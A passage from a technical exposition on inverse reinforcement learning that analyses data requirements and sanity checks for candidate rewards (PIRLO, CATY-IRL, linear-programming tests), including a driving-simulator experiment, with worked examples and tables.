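The bound can be very loose even in a tiny problem. In the two-action example $H$ is 2, so $8H^3$ is 64. At a radius of 0.2 the term is 12.8, but no two rewards can be more than 4 apart, so the bound gives no information. PIRLO still settles most values of $x$ at that radius, as the next calculation shows. The theorems establish that the data needed grow polynomially rather than exponentially, but they don't help in deciding how much data to collect.

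### How the margin sets the sample size

Suppose the behavioural data happen to give the correct estimates, 0.8 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$. A radius of 0.2 means that an action's probabilities can change by at most 0.2 in total. Since any probability added to $G$ is taken from $L$, the chance of $G$ can move by at most 0.1 either way. Action $a$ is then worth between 0.7 and 0.9, and $b$ between $x+0.3$ and $x+0.5$. PIRLO certifies the reward if the lowest value of $a$ is at least the highest value of $b$, which means $x\le 0.2$. It rejects the reward if the highest value of $a$ is below the lowest value of $b$, which means $x>0.6$. It leaves the reward undecided if $0.2<x\le 0.6$.

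At a radius of 0.05 the same calculation gives an undecided range of 0.35 to 0.45. In general the range extends one radius to each side of 0.4, so PIRLO settles a reward once the radius is smaller than its margin, the distance between $x$ and 0.4. For an action with $N$ tries, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{N}},\qquad \beta=\ln\frac{4Z}{\delta}+(S_{\max}-1)\ln\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{N}{S_{\max}-1}\Big)\Big).$$

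If we ignore the slow growth of $\beta$, sixteen times as much data cuts the radius to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05, and the data needed grow as one over the square of the margin. The next table includes the growth of $\beta$, with $\delta=0.05$ and six covered triples (two actions in each of the three states).

| Candidate reward | Margin | Tries needed of each action |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0.4 | About 150 |
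| $x=0.2$ | 0.2 | About 690 |
| $x=0.3$ | 0.1 | About 3,000 |
| $x=0.35$ | 0.05 | About 13,300 |
| $x=0.39$ | 0.01 | About 400,000 |

With the logarithm included, shrinking the radius from 0.2 to 0.05 takes about 19 times the data instead of 16. The table also assumes that the estimates are exact. Real estimates can be off by up to the radius, which can shift the whole undecided range by that amount. To be sure of certifying $x=0.3$ at the same confidence, one needs a radius of 0.05, which takes about 13,300 tries instead of 3,000.

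These numbers are high for such a small problem. An analyst who cared only about $x=0.3$ and fixed the sample size in advance would need fewer than 900 tries of each action, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. PIRLO needs more because its guarantee covers all transition probabilities, all candidate rewards and all sample sizes at once.

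### The cost of seeing every state the expert visits

The expert's dataset has a different job. It has to show every state that the expert reaches, at each stage. One sighting is enough, because the expert is deterministic, so the number of expert trajectories does not depend on $\epsilon$. It depends on the rarest state. If the expert visits a state in 1 per cent of trajectories, the chance of missing it in $n$ trajectories is $0.99^n$, and this falls to 5 per cent at

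$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.$$

A state visited in 0.1 per cent of trajectories requires about ten times as many trajectories as one visited in 1 per cent. Having many rare states increases the number required much less than having one very rare state. Lazzati and colleagues' proof, which sets aside a quarter of $\delta$ for the risk of missing a state, would require about 895 trajectories for a hundred states that each have a 1 per cent chance of being visited in a trajectory.

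A certification can be wrong if the expert's dataset misses such a state. Suppose $a$ leads one time in a hundred to a rare state $R$, where the expert takes an action with reward 0 although another has reward 5. The expert is then not optimal under this reward. But PIRLO compares actions only in states that appear in the dataset, so if $R$ is missing, it can still certify the reward.

A rejection can also be wrong. Suppose instead that every action in $R$ gives a reward of 100. This adds 1 to the value of $a$, so a reward with $x=1$ fits, because $a$ is worth 1.8 and $b$ is worth 1.4. PIRLO relies on the assumption that the expert's actions never lead to states missing from the data. Without $R$, $a$ can be worth at most 1, while $b$ gives a reward of 1 immediately and may still lead to $G$. Given enough data on $b$, PIRLO therefore rejects this reward even though it fits.

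Lazzati and colleagues reduce the second risk by also allowing any state that follows the expert's action in the behavioural data. Such a state is also a sign that the expert's dataset is too small, because if the behavioural policy reached $R$ by taking the expert's action, the expert must sometimes reach $R$ too.

Missing a triple that only the behavioural policy visits is less serious. PIRLO treats the action as untried, which mainly leaves more rewards undecided. The formal guarantee, however, assumes that every covered triple has appeared in the data. Lazzati and colleagues also suggest ignoring all triples visited less often than some threshold, provided this doesn't exclude the expert's own actions. The bounds for $d_\infty$ then depend on the threshold instead of the rarest triple, but the resulting sets are no longer the tightest that the data allow.

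### Is this much data necessary?

All of these theorems give amounts of data that are sufficient. A lower bound would give an amount that no algorithm can do without. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has bounds of both kinds, and they match. It considers a learner who can ask for a sample from any state, action and stage, and who can query the expert anywhere. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

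$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

The $S$ inside the bracket comes from the Hausdorff distance, which measures error on the reward where the estimate does worst. The learner therefore has to estimate each action's whole distribution over next states, not just one average. An earlier bound for discounted problems, which used an easier measure of error, lacks this factor.

This result does not carry over to a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot choose what to sample. If a policy takes an action in one trajectory out of a hundred, collecting one sample of that action takes a hundred trajectories on average. Comparing $H^3$ directly with $H^6$ would be misleading, because the distances differ and the formula counts single transitions, while Lazzati and colleagues count whole trajectories.

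In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) study fixed datasets. Their offline algorithm needs on the order of $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C^*$ measures how poorly the dataset matches the behaviour of interest. They also prove lower bounds and describe their results as optimal up to a small factor. Lazzati and colleagues object that the lower bound is not tight because it does not depend on $\delta$.

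The two groups also estimate different things. Zhao and colleagues estimate a reward mapping, which Lazzati and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper as describing each reward by its value function and the advantages of its actions. This mapping corresponds to the stricter 2021 definition of the feasible set, so we cannot use their bounds to determine how much data the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets require.

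Lazzati and colleagues left that question open in 2024. Without a lower bound for their own problem, one cannot tell whether it really requires $H^6$ or the proof just gives a loose bound, though the two-action example suggests that the bound is at least partly loose. Later work on feasible sets has also taken up other questions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, for instance, proves that the feasible set shrinks as one adds imperfect demonstrators, and proposes an offline algorithm for high-dimensional environments.

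## Results of the check on human driving data

Most recordings of people are far smaller than the datasets in these theorems, so testing PIRLO on an ordinary one is useful. Lazzati and colleagues did this in what they call an illustrative experiment, using data that another research team had collected from ten people driving a car on a three-lane highway in a traffic simulator. The data contain 50 trips per driver, each with 400 stages of a tenth of a second, or about five and a half hours of driving in total. At each stage, the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward.

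The team had described each situation by 25 features, including speeds and distances to other cars. PIRLO needs a finite list of states, so Lazzati and colleagues replaced these with five coarse features. Three indicate whether a vehicle is to the left, to the right or in front. The fourth indicates whether the car is changing lane, and the fifth sorts its speed into five levels. This gives $2^4\times5=80$ states.

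The check used the pooled trips of all ten drivers as the behavioural dataset and treated one driver at a time as the expert. Pooling provides some information about actions the expert did not try. If one driver stayed behind a slow car, the trips of another who overtook may show where overtaking would have led.

They then wrote three rewards by hand and ran the check on each for every driver.

| Candidate reward | What it pays | Verdict |
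|---|---|---|
| $r_{BC}$ | A positive amount for the driver's own actions | Certified for all ten |
| $r$ | A negative amount when the right lane is not free, when there is a car in front, and when the car changes lane | Undecided for Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin and Judy; rejected for Alice, Craig, Eve and Grace |
| $-r$ | The opposite of $r$ | Rejected for all ten |

PIRLO certified only one reward, which restates what the driver did. It did not certify $r$, the only reward that might explain the driving, for any driver.

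### Why the copying reward passed

$r_{BC}$ passes the check almost entirely because of how it is built. Suppose it gives 1 for the driver's recorded action in every state and stage where the driver was recorded, and 0 otherwise. With 100 stages left, a driver who keeps to the recorded actions receives a total of 100, while any other action gives 0 now and at most 99 later. So $r_{BC}$, like the reward of 0 and $-1$ described earlier, passes whatever the transition probabilities are. It would also pass for a driver who picked a random action for each state and stage and then stuck to it.

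Even so, it passed only after Lazzati and colleagues had removed some of the data. In the pooled trips, a driver's usual action sometimes leads to a state that never appears in that driver's own recordings. For example, Alice may always reach familiar states when she continues forward, while Bob once did the same from the same starting point and reached a state that Alice never visited. The recordings do not show what Alice would do there, so $r_{BC}$ gives her no reward in that state. In PIRLO's worst case, she ends up in such states and stays there, which makes her action worth 1, against as much as 99 for the alternative. Lazzati and colleagues confirm that $r_{BC}$ would have lost its certification if they had kept these samples, which their coarser states had made more common.

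The reward of 0 and $-1$ would have made the removal unnecessary, as long as it assigned 0 to every action in unfamiliar states. The driver's action would then be worth 0 even in the worst case, and any departure from it would be worth at most $-1$.

Removing the samples also affects the other verdicts, because it changes the estimated transition model in the driver's favour. If two of the ten samples of an action end in unfamiliar states, removing them lowers the estimated chance of reaching such states from 20 per cent to zero.

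The $1-\delta$ guarantee does not strictly apply either, because each removed sample was evidence that the driver's own recordings had missed a state. Such gaps are unsurprising with 50 trips per driver, since a state that a driver reaches in 1 per cent of trips has a 60 per cent chance of appearing in none of the 50.

### Why the driving reward was never certified

Lazzati and colleagues report that the reduction to 80 states made the drivers' policies look more random. The original features include the distance to the car in front, but the reduced ones record only whether there is one. A driver who stays behind a car 100 metres away and overtakes one 20 metres away may be consistent, but in the reduced data this driver takes two different actions in the same state.

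PIRLO assumes a deterministic expert and keeps one recorded action for each state and stage. If it keeps the rarer action, it tests a way of driving that the person seldom used. The reduced states also omit the car's lane, which makes a preference for the right lane hard to express.

The small amount of data is probably a bigger obstacle, although the authors do not discuss it for this experiment. PIRLO estimates a separate transition model for each stage, so the 200,000 recorded steps provide only 500 per stage, spread over as many as 240 state-action combinations. Most of these steps are "continue forward", so there is even less data on lane changes.

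The formula for the radius shows roughly how little PIRLO can learn from this data. If the drivers reach 20 different states at each stage and $\delta$ is 0.05 (both figures are assumptions), the radius for an action with 50 visits is about 1.5, where 2 would mean that the data provide no information. PIRLO then has to consider models that move up to 76 per cent of the probability to other next states. Even if all 500 trips had taken the same action from the same state, it would have to allow for a shift of 31 per cent.

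Over a long horizon, these errors add up. Suppose $r$ gives a penalty of 1 for each stage with a car in front and 1 for a lane change, and 200 stages remain. If the chance of having a car in front can be off by 0.31 at every stage, the total penalty can be about 62 higher or lower than the estimate. A driver who stays in lane immediately avoids a penalty of 1, far too little to offset this uncertainty. PIRLO could certify $r$ only if the driver's action were also better in every such comparison, in every recorded state and at every stage.

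PIRLO may add to the problem by valuing the driver's action under one transition model and the alternative under another, which can only leave more rewards undecided.

The six undecided verdicts therefore give very little information about Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin and Judy. With this much data, PIRLO would probably return the same verdict for a driver simulated to be optimal under $r$. Running PIRLO on such a driver would show whether the dataset is large enough to certify any reward of this kind.

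The same trips would yield more information if we assumed that the transition probabilities are the same at every stage. This seems reasonable for a simulator whose traffic rules don't change during a trip, although the coarse states hide details that may change. If the drivers reached the same 20 states at every stage, an action with 50 visits per stage would have 20,000 in total, and the possible shift in its probabilities would fall from 76 per cent to about 6. Over 400 stages, that shift could still be too large to certify $r$, but the undecided range would be considerably narrower.

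### What could have caused the rejections

PIRLO could make rejections even with data this thin because the driver's action is much easier to rule out as the best one near the end of a trip. With hundreds of stages left, PIRLO can hardly ever rule it out, since later rewards could make up for almost any immediate loss.

No rewards follow stage 400, so the comparison there depends only on immediate rewards. If the lane-change term in $r$ applies to the action of turning, then $-r$ rewards turning and fails the check for any driver who continues forward at stage 400. Nearly everyone continues forward at nearly every stage, so $-r$ could fail for all ten drivers without any data on where the actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues expected this reward to fail. Its failure is a useful check on the software but weak evidence that PIRLO can detect a wrong reward that looks plausible.

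The same mechanism could cause $r$ to be rejected. A driver who starts to overtake just before the recording stops incurs the penalty for changing lane but gets no benefit within the 400 stages. The driver may have expected the trip to continue, and PIRLO would count the manoeuvre as a mistake only because the recording ends there. The published results list the verdicts but not the states and stages that caused them, so we can't tell how often this happened.

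However, the rejections do not look random. The team that collected the data had already sorted the drivers into four clusters using a different IRL method. It assumes that each driver weighs three penalties, and it estimates the weights, which add up to 1. One penalty is for not moving to the right when the driver could, one is for changing lanes, and one grows as the car in front gets closer.

| Drivers | Weight on an unused free right lane | Weight on lane changes | Weight on the car in front | PIRLO's verdict on $r$ |
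|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Eve, Grace | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Rejected |
| Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | Undecided |
| Craig | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Judy | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Undecided |

PIRLO gave all drivers in the same cluster the same verdict. Only two of the 210 ways to reject four drivers out of ten would do this, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the clusters and the verdicts come from the same trips, so the match is not independent evidence about what the drivers wanted. The four rejected drivers also have the four highest weights on using a free right lane.

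This result is surprising because the reward was meant to reflect good driving. The team that collected the data considered Alice, Eve and Grace the best-behaved drivers because they kept to the right and overtook slow vehicles. Lazzati and colleagues note that the rejected drivers come from these two clusters. They caution that $r$ is not exactly the reward from the earlier work and that their states are coarser.

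The earlier penalty applies when the right lane is free, which encourages drivers to move over, but Lazzati and colleagues describe $r$ as penalising drivers when the right lane is not free. This difference may matter a great deal. If "not free" in the data also covers having no lane on the right, a car in the rightmost lane is penalised at every stage. Keeping right would then be a poor strategy under $r$, and it would be reasonable for PIRLO to reject $r$ for drivers who keep right.

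This explanation is inferred from the wording, and the experiment's code may use the original sign. In that case, late lane changes are a more likely cause, since drivers who return to the right after overtaking have to change lanes more often. Either way, the rejections do not show that these four people cared less about speed or safety. A repeat of the check could reverse the sign of the first penalty and leave out comparisons in the last few seconds of each trip. It could also give each cluster its own reward weights, because a single $r$ cannot represent such different trade-offs.

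## Graded tests for large state spaces and imperfect experts

PIRLO tests whether the expert achieves exactly the highest possible return, so a driver who makes one needless lane change in 400 stages fails, as does one who changes lanes at random. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proposed scoring each reward $r$ by the expert's optimality gap, which is the best achievable return under $r$ minus the expert's return under $r$. They call this score (non)compatibility.

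$$C(r)=J^*(r)-J(\pi^E;r)$$

They give the example of a person who picks a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and $-1$ to the soup. Another assigns $-1$ to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup. The exact test rejects both, but the first has a gap of 0.01 and the second has a gap of 2. A third reward, which assigns 0.99 to the muffin, $-1$ to the cake and 1 to the soup, also has a gap of 0.01, even if the person likes cake and hates soup. The score doesn't reflect this mistake because choosing the muffin shows nothing about how the cake compares with the soup.

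In the two-action example, the gap is 0 when $x\le 0.4$ and $x-0.4$ otherwise. It is 0 for $x=0.3$ and 0.1 for $x=0.5$.

The sanity check then becomes a classification problem. The user supplies a set of candidate rewards and a threshold $\Delta\ge 0$, and the algorithm must return "true" for every reward with $C(r)\le\Delta$ and "false" for the rest. With $\Delta=0$, the accepted rewards are exactly the feasible set. With $\Delta=0.1$, they include every $x$ up to 0.5, and a planner given $x=0.5$ would take $b$, which the expert never does.

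### Why the feasible set does not scale

The amounts of data in the earlier theorems grow with the number of states, which is unworkable when the states are camera images or continuous positions. Reinforcement learning theorists often deal with this by assuming a linear MDP. Each state-action pair is described by $d$ known numbers, called features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. The assumption is strong, but it makes ordinary reinforcement learning possible with an amount of data that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states.

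It doesn't do the same for the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove this in the 2025 paper with a problem that has one stage, $S$ starting states and two actions. The single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so a reward is one number $\theta$, received for the first action in every state. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, only $\theta=0$ fits, because a positive $\theta$ makes the second action a mistake and a negative one makes the first action a mistake. A learner that has not seen the expert in every state cannot tell which case applies, so it needs at least $S$ observations, even if it can choose which states to observe.

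The optimality gap hardly changes between the two cases. If all starting states are equally likely, the expert with one exception has a gap of $\theta/S$ for positive $\theta$. With a million states and $\theta=1$, the gap is one millionth, and a learner who never sees the exception loses almost nothing.

The difficulty is the expert's policy, because a linear MDP places no restriction on it. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner that already knows the policy can estimate the feasible set from an amount of data that does not depend on $S$. Linear rewards can also make the exact test too strict to be useful. If no weighting of the features separates the expert's actions from the others at any stage, the feasible set contains only the reward that is zero everywhere.

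### How CATY-IRL classifies a reward

CATY-IRL, short for "compatibility for IRL", is the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues propose for this problem. It works online, which means that the learner has a fixed set of expert recordings but can act in the environment to find out where actions lead. It has four steps:

1. Explore the environment with a reward-free exploration algorithm, which collects data good enough to plan for any reward that someone specifies later. This step does not use the expert's recordings.
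2. Estimate the expert's return by adding up the candidate reward along each recorded trajectory and averaging the totals.
3. Estimate the best achievable return by planning with the candidate reward on the exploration data. In small problems, this means estimating the transition probabilities and working backwards from the last stage.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second and answer "true" if the result is at most the threshold.

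Take $x=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, and suppose the expert reaches $G$ in 79 per cent of its recordings, so its estimated return is 0.79. Suppose also that the chance of $G$ estimated from the exploration data is 0.81 after $a$ and 0.42 after $b$. The best action is then $b$, with a value of 0.92, and the estimated gap is 0.13. CATY-IRL outputs "false", although the true gap of 0.1 just meets the threshold. The estimated gap can even be negative, because the expert's return and the best return are estimated from separate data.

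Step 2 avoids the dependence on the number of states because it averages total rewards, which doesn't require listing what the expert does in each state. In the example, about 3,500 recordings are enough to estimate the return to within 0.025 with 97.5 per cent confidence. The number would be the same with a million states, provided the total reward on each trajectory still lay between 0 and 1.

Rare states also affect a graded test less than they affect PIRLO, which can wrongly certify a reward if the recordings don't include the state $R$, where the expert gives up 5. The expert reaches $R$ only one time in a hundred, so its mistake there adds 0.05 to the gap, and a graded test that misses it is off by at most that much.

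The next table shows how much data is enough to estimate every gap to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. $A$ is the number of actions, and $n$ is the number of candidate rewards.

| Problem | Expert trajectories | Exploration trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, all possible rewards | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\ln\frac1\delta\big)$ |
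| Finite states, a few rewards | $\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac n\delta$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\,n\ln\frac n\delta$ |
| Linear MDP, all possible rewards | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\big(d+\ln\frac1\delta\big)$ |

The second row covers checking a single reward, where the exploration needed grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$. In the last row, it does not depend on $S$. For finite states, Lazzati and colleagues also prove lower bounds on exploration that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They have no such bound for linear MDPs, and they leave testing the algorithm on data outside the paper's scope.

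### Errors near the threshold

CATY-IRL always returns "true" or "false", and the answer can be wrong when the true gap is within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. PIRLO would leave such a case undecided. A user can add an undecided verdict to CATY-IRL by accepting a reward when its estimated gap is at most $\Delta-\epsilon$, rejecting it when the estimate is above $\Delta+\epsilon$, and leaving it undecided otherwise. Lazzati and colleagues offer the two cut-offs as alternatives, one to avoid false acceptances and the other to avoid false rejections. Using them together makes both kinds of error unlikely. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the combined rule accepts every $x$ up to 0.4, rejects every $x$ above 0.6, and may leave values in between undecided.

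This does not work for the exact test, where $\Delta=0$. A feasible reward has a gap of exactly 0, so an estimate that is off by less than $\epsilon$ stays above $-\epsilon$, and the rule can't accept the reward. PIRLO can certify $x=0.3$ because it uses the margin of 0.1 by which $a$ beats $b$. The optimality gap ignores this margin and is the same for $x=0.3$ and $x=-1000$. With finite data, a graded test can therefore establish that the expert is close to optimal under a reward, but not that it is exactly optimal.

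A simpler choice is to compare the estimated gap directly with a threshold of $\epsilon$. As Lazzati and colleagues note, the algorithm then accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and any other reward it accepts has a true gap of at most $2\epsilon$.

### Graded verdicts from a fixed dataset

Without exploration, the graded test runs into the same coverage problem as the exact one, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that even unlimited data may not allow a reliable estimate of the gap. They replace it with two numbers, the smallest and the largest gap among all transition models that agree with the true one on the covered triples:

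$$C^{\text{best}}(r)=\min_{p'\equiv p}C(r;p'),\qquad C^{\text{worst}}(r)=\max_{p'\equiv p}C(r;p').$$

The rewards with a worst gap of zero form the sub-feasible set, and those with a best gap of zero form the super-feasible set. (The 2025 paper prints the inclusion between them in reverse, but its definitions imply this order.)

If nobody has tried $b$, it could be worth anything from $x$ to $x+1$, so for $x=0.3$ the gap is between 0 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the largest possible gap is small enough when $x\le -0.1$, and the smallest possible gap is too large when $x>0.9$. The exact test's limits are $-0.2$ and 0.8, so the threshold raises both by 0.1 and leaves the unsettled range between them equally wide.

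The offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the expert's return as before and then plans twice, first assuming that each untried action leads to the most valuable next state and then the least valuable. It returns one answer for the worst gap and one for the best. If both are "true", the reward passes. If both are "false", it fails. If they differ, the data do not cover enough to decide. For covered actions, the algorithm treats the estimated probabilities as exact, as IRLO does, so a careful user still has to allow for an error of $\epsilon$ in each number.

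A single reward requires on the order of $H^5/(\rho_b\,\epsilon^2)$ behavioural trajectories, plus enough to see every covered triple at least once. For all rewards together, the first term becomes $H^4S/(\rho_b\,\epsilon^2)$. PIRLO's bound contains $H^6$, but the two bounds are not directly comparable because $\epsilon$ is an error in a return here and a distance between sets of rewards in PIRLO's bound. The graded version also drops the assumption that the behavioural policy covers the expert's path. It is still limited to finite and fairly small state spaces because coverage is defined triple by triple.

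A positive threshold lets the test accept some explanations that the expert's own data could not confirm. With only recordings of the expert, the exact test can never certify $x=0.3$, because $b$ gives a higher immediate reward than $a$. The graded test accepts it if $\Delta$ is at least 0.5. However, with full knowledge of $b$, a threshold of 0.5 would accept every $x$ up to 0.9.

### Imperfect experts and the choice of a threshold

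People rarely behave optimally, and sometimes we know roughly how far they fall short. If the expert's shortfall lies between $L$ and $U$, Lazzati and colleagues score a reward by how far its gap is from that interval:

$$C^{L,U}(r)=\max\{L-C(r),\;0,\;C(r)-U\}.$$

Suppose we know that the expert in the two-action example loses between 0.05 and 0.2. The reward with $x=0.5$ now fits perfectly, because its gap of 0.1 is within that range. The reward with $x=0.3$ scores 0.05, because under it the expert loses less than the known minimum. CATY-IRL needs no more data for this score than for the original one, and the bounds on the amount of data do not depend on $L$ or $U$.

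The result of any threshold test on the gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the example by 10 changes no decision, but at $x=0.5$ it raises the gap from 0.1 to 1, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects the reward. Dividing every reward by 100 lowers the gap at $x=10$ from 9.6 to 0.096, so the reward passes. Lazzati and colleagues restrict rewards to between $-1$ and 1, which limits how far rewards can be scaled up but not how far they can be scaled down.

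Lazzati and colleagues also consider a ratio, the expert's return divided by the best achievable return. At $x=0.5$ it is $0.8/0.9$, or about 0.89. Multiplying the rewards by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding 1 to the reward at each of the two stages raises it to $2.8/2.9$, or about 0.97, even though neither change affects any decision. The ratio also requires nonnegative rewards. They conclude that neither measure is perfect and keep the difference between the two returns, because most of the reinforcement learning literature uses it and it is easier to analyse.

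A threshold that looks small can be large relative to the differences in return between policies. At $x=0.5$, choosing by coin toss earns 0.85 on average, while the expert earns 0.8. A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts a reward under which the expert does worse than chance. Comparing the expert with a random policy under the candidate reward would reveal this and takes little computation.

The threshold can allow for noise in the demonstrations, for an expert whose shortfall is unknown, or for the user's preference between false acceptances and false rejections. The allowance for sampling noise follows from the amount of data. Someone who knows the expert and the units of the reward has to set the allowance for the expert's shortfall, because the same behaviour has a different shortfall under every reward. They should set it before seeing the candidate's score, because otherwise they can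 make any reward pass.

### A linear-programming test for one expert

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an adjustable tolerance in a similar way. Its method uses only recordings of the expert, in discounted problems with no fixed last stage and discount factor $\gamma$. A policy's visitation frequency $d(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The policy's return is the sum of $d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the reward, so a standard solver can search for rewards that meet a set of linear conditions.

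A reward passes if there is a value function $v$ that satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)+m(v)-\sum_{s,a}\hat d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\epsilon_g,$$

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad -1\le r(s,a)\le 1.$$

$\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and hats mark estimates from the recordings. The second condition makes $v$ at least as large as the return any policy could achieve, so the first sum is an upper limit on the best return. The third sum is the expert's estimated return. The first condition therefore limits the optimality gap to the tolerance $\epsilon_g$, with $m(v)$ as a safety margin for estimation errors.

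The guarantee applies to a confidence set of visitation frequencies. This differs from PIRLO's confidence set, which contains transition models. It consists of frequencies that are possible in the environment and at most $B$ times the expert's own, where the user chooses $B$. From $N$ trajectories of length $H$, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, no policy in the set beats the expert by more than

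$$\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac1\delta}+B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\tfrac{2SA}{N}\ln\tfrac2\delta}.$$

The second term accounts for rewards after the recordings stop, and the last two account for sampling error.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee can be relied on only for policies that keep to actions in the expert's data. They state that a large enough $B$ brings every policy into the set, which would make the expert nearly optimal overall, but this cannot be right for actions that the expert never takes. Their method gives such actions a reward of zero, so in the two-action example it would pass the reward with $x=0$ once there were enough recordings. But the recordings do not show where $b$ leads. If it always leads to $G$, then $b$ is worth 1 and the expert falls short by 0.2.

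Their experiments used random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. The true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in every state, and each trajectory had 20 steps. They compared the optimal visitation frequencies under the learned reward with those under the true reward, over 200 runs for each sample size. The linear programme generally matched the true frequencies more closely than a maximum-likelihood method did, and a tolerance of $0.001/\sqrt N$ worked better than $0.01/\sqrt N$. The formal guarantee is too loose to explain much of this success, because with $B=2$ its second term alone is about 1.08, while no policy in these problems can lose more than 0.1 under the true reward.

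A stricter tolerance does not rule out uninformative rewards, since the reward that is zero everywhere passes even at $\epsilon_g=0$. To choose a useful reward, Kim and colleagues look among those that pass for the one under which the expert most outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

### Several demonstrators with declared limits

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends the linear programme to several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short. A reward passes if a single value function satisfies the second condition above, with the true transition probabilities, and

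$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

This is the optimality-gap test with a separate threshold for each demonstrator.

A poor demonstrator can supply information that a good one does not. Suppose that in the two-action example, one person takes $a$ and is within 0.1 of optimal, and another takes $b$ and is within 0.2. The first person's demonstrations imply $x\le 0.5$ but set no lower limit on $x$. The second person's imply $0.8-(x+0.4)\le 0.2$, so $x\ge 0.2$.

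The result depends on how accurate the declared limits are. If the true value is $x=0.1$, the person who takes $b$ falls short by 0.3, so a declared limit of 0.2 excludes the true value. The theorems therefore assume that the limits do not rule out any of the rewards one hopes to recover. Limits that are too generous keep the true value but rule out few others. For example, a limit of 0.5 for the second person would allow any $x$ down to $-0.1$.

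Two theorems bound how wrong a surviving reward can be about the truly optimal policy. The first bound is the distance between the optimal policy's visitation frequencies and some mixture of the demonstrators', plus the mixture's average declared limit. It is small only if the mixture comes close to optimal behaviour. The second theorem works without a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, and that this limit almost exactly equals the demonstrator's shortfall under a correct reward. In practice, someone would have to know how bad each demonstrator is, not just an upper limit.

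To fix the scale, the method requires rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This prevents the user from shrinking a reward until it passes, but a reward can still pass if it is spread over many state-action pairs. Because visitation frequencies add up to 1, no policy can earn more than the reward's largest entry. With a limit of 0.1, every reward whose largest entry is at most 0.1 therefore passes, whatever the demonstrators do.

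The experiment used that limit for every demonstrator in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only a single portal. Using 100 trajectories per demonstrator, the linear programme selected the reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. The table shows the optimality gap of the truly optimal policy under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps, with a maximum entropy method for comparison.

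| Demonstrators | Method | Gap with 1 | Gap with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Linear programme | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Linear programme | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is the more impressive, because none of the 20 demonstrators was close to optimal.

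They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model scored the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one in 63.7 per cent of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant score would achieve.

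Both experiments are evidence that the method selects good rewards. They are weaker evidence about the check itself, because much of the success came from the selection rule and the paper does not report how many bad rewards also met the limits. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is reasonable for training a policy but circular for a sanity check, because limits chosen to suit a reward do not test it independently.

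## Telling rewards apart by likelihood when the demonstrator is noisy

The optimality gap adds up everything a demonstrator loses, but it doesn't use the frequency of each action to work out how much better one action is than another. This becomes possible if we assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. The standard version of this assumption is the softmax rule, also known as the logit or maximum entropy model:

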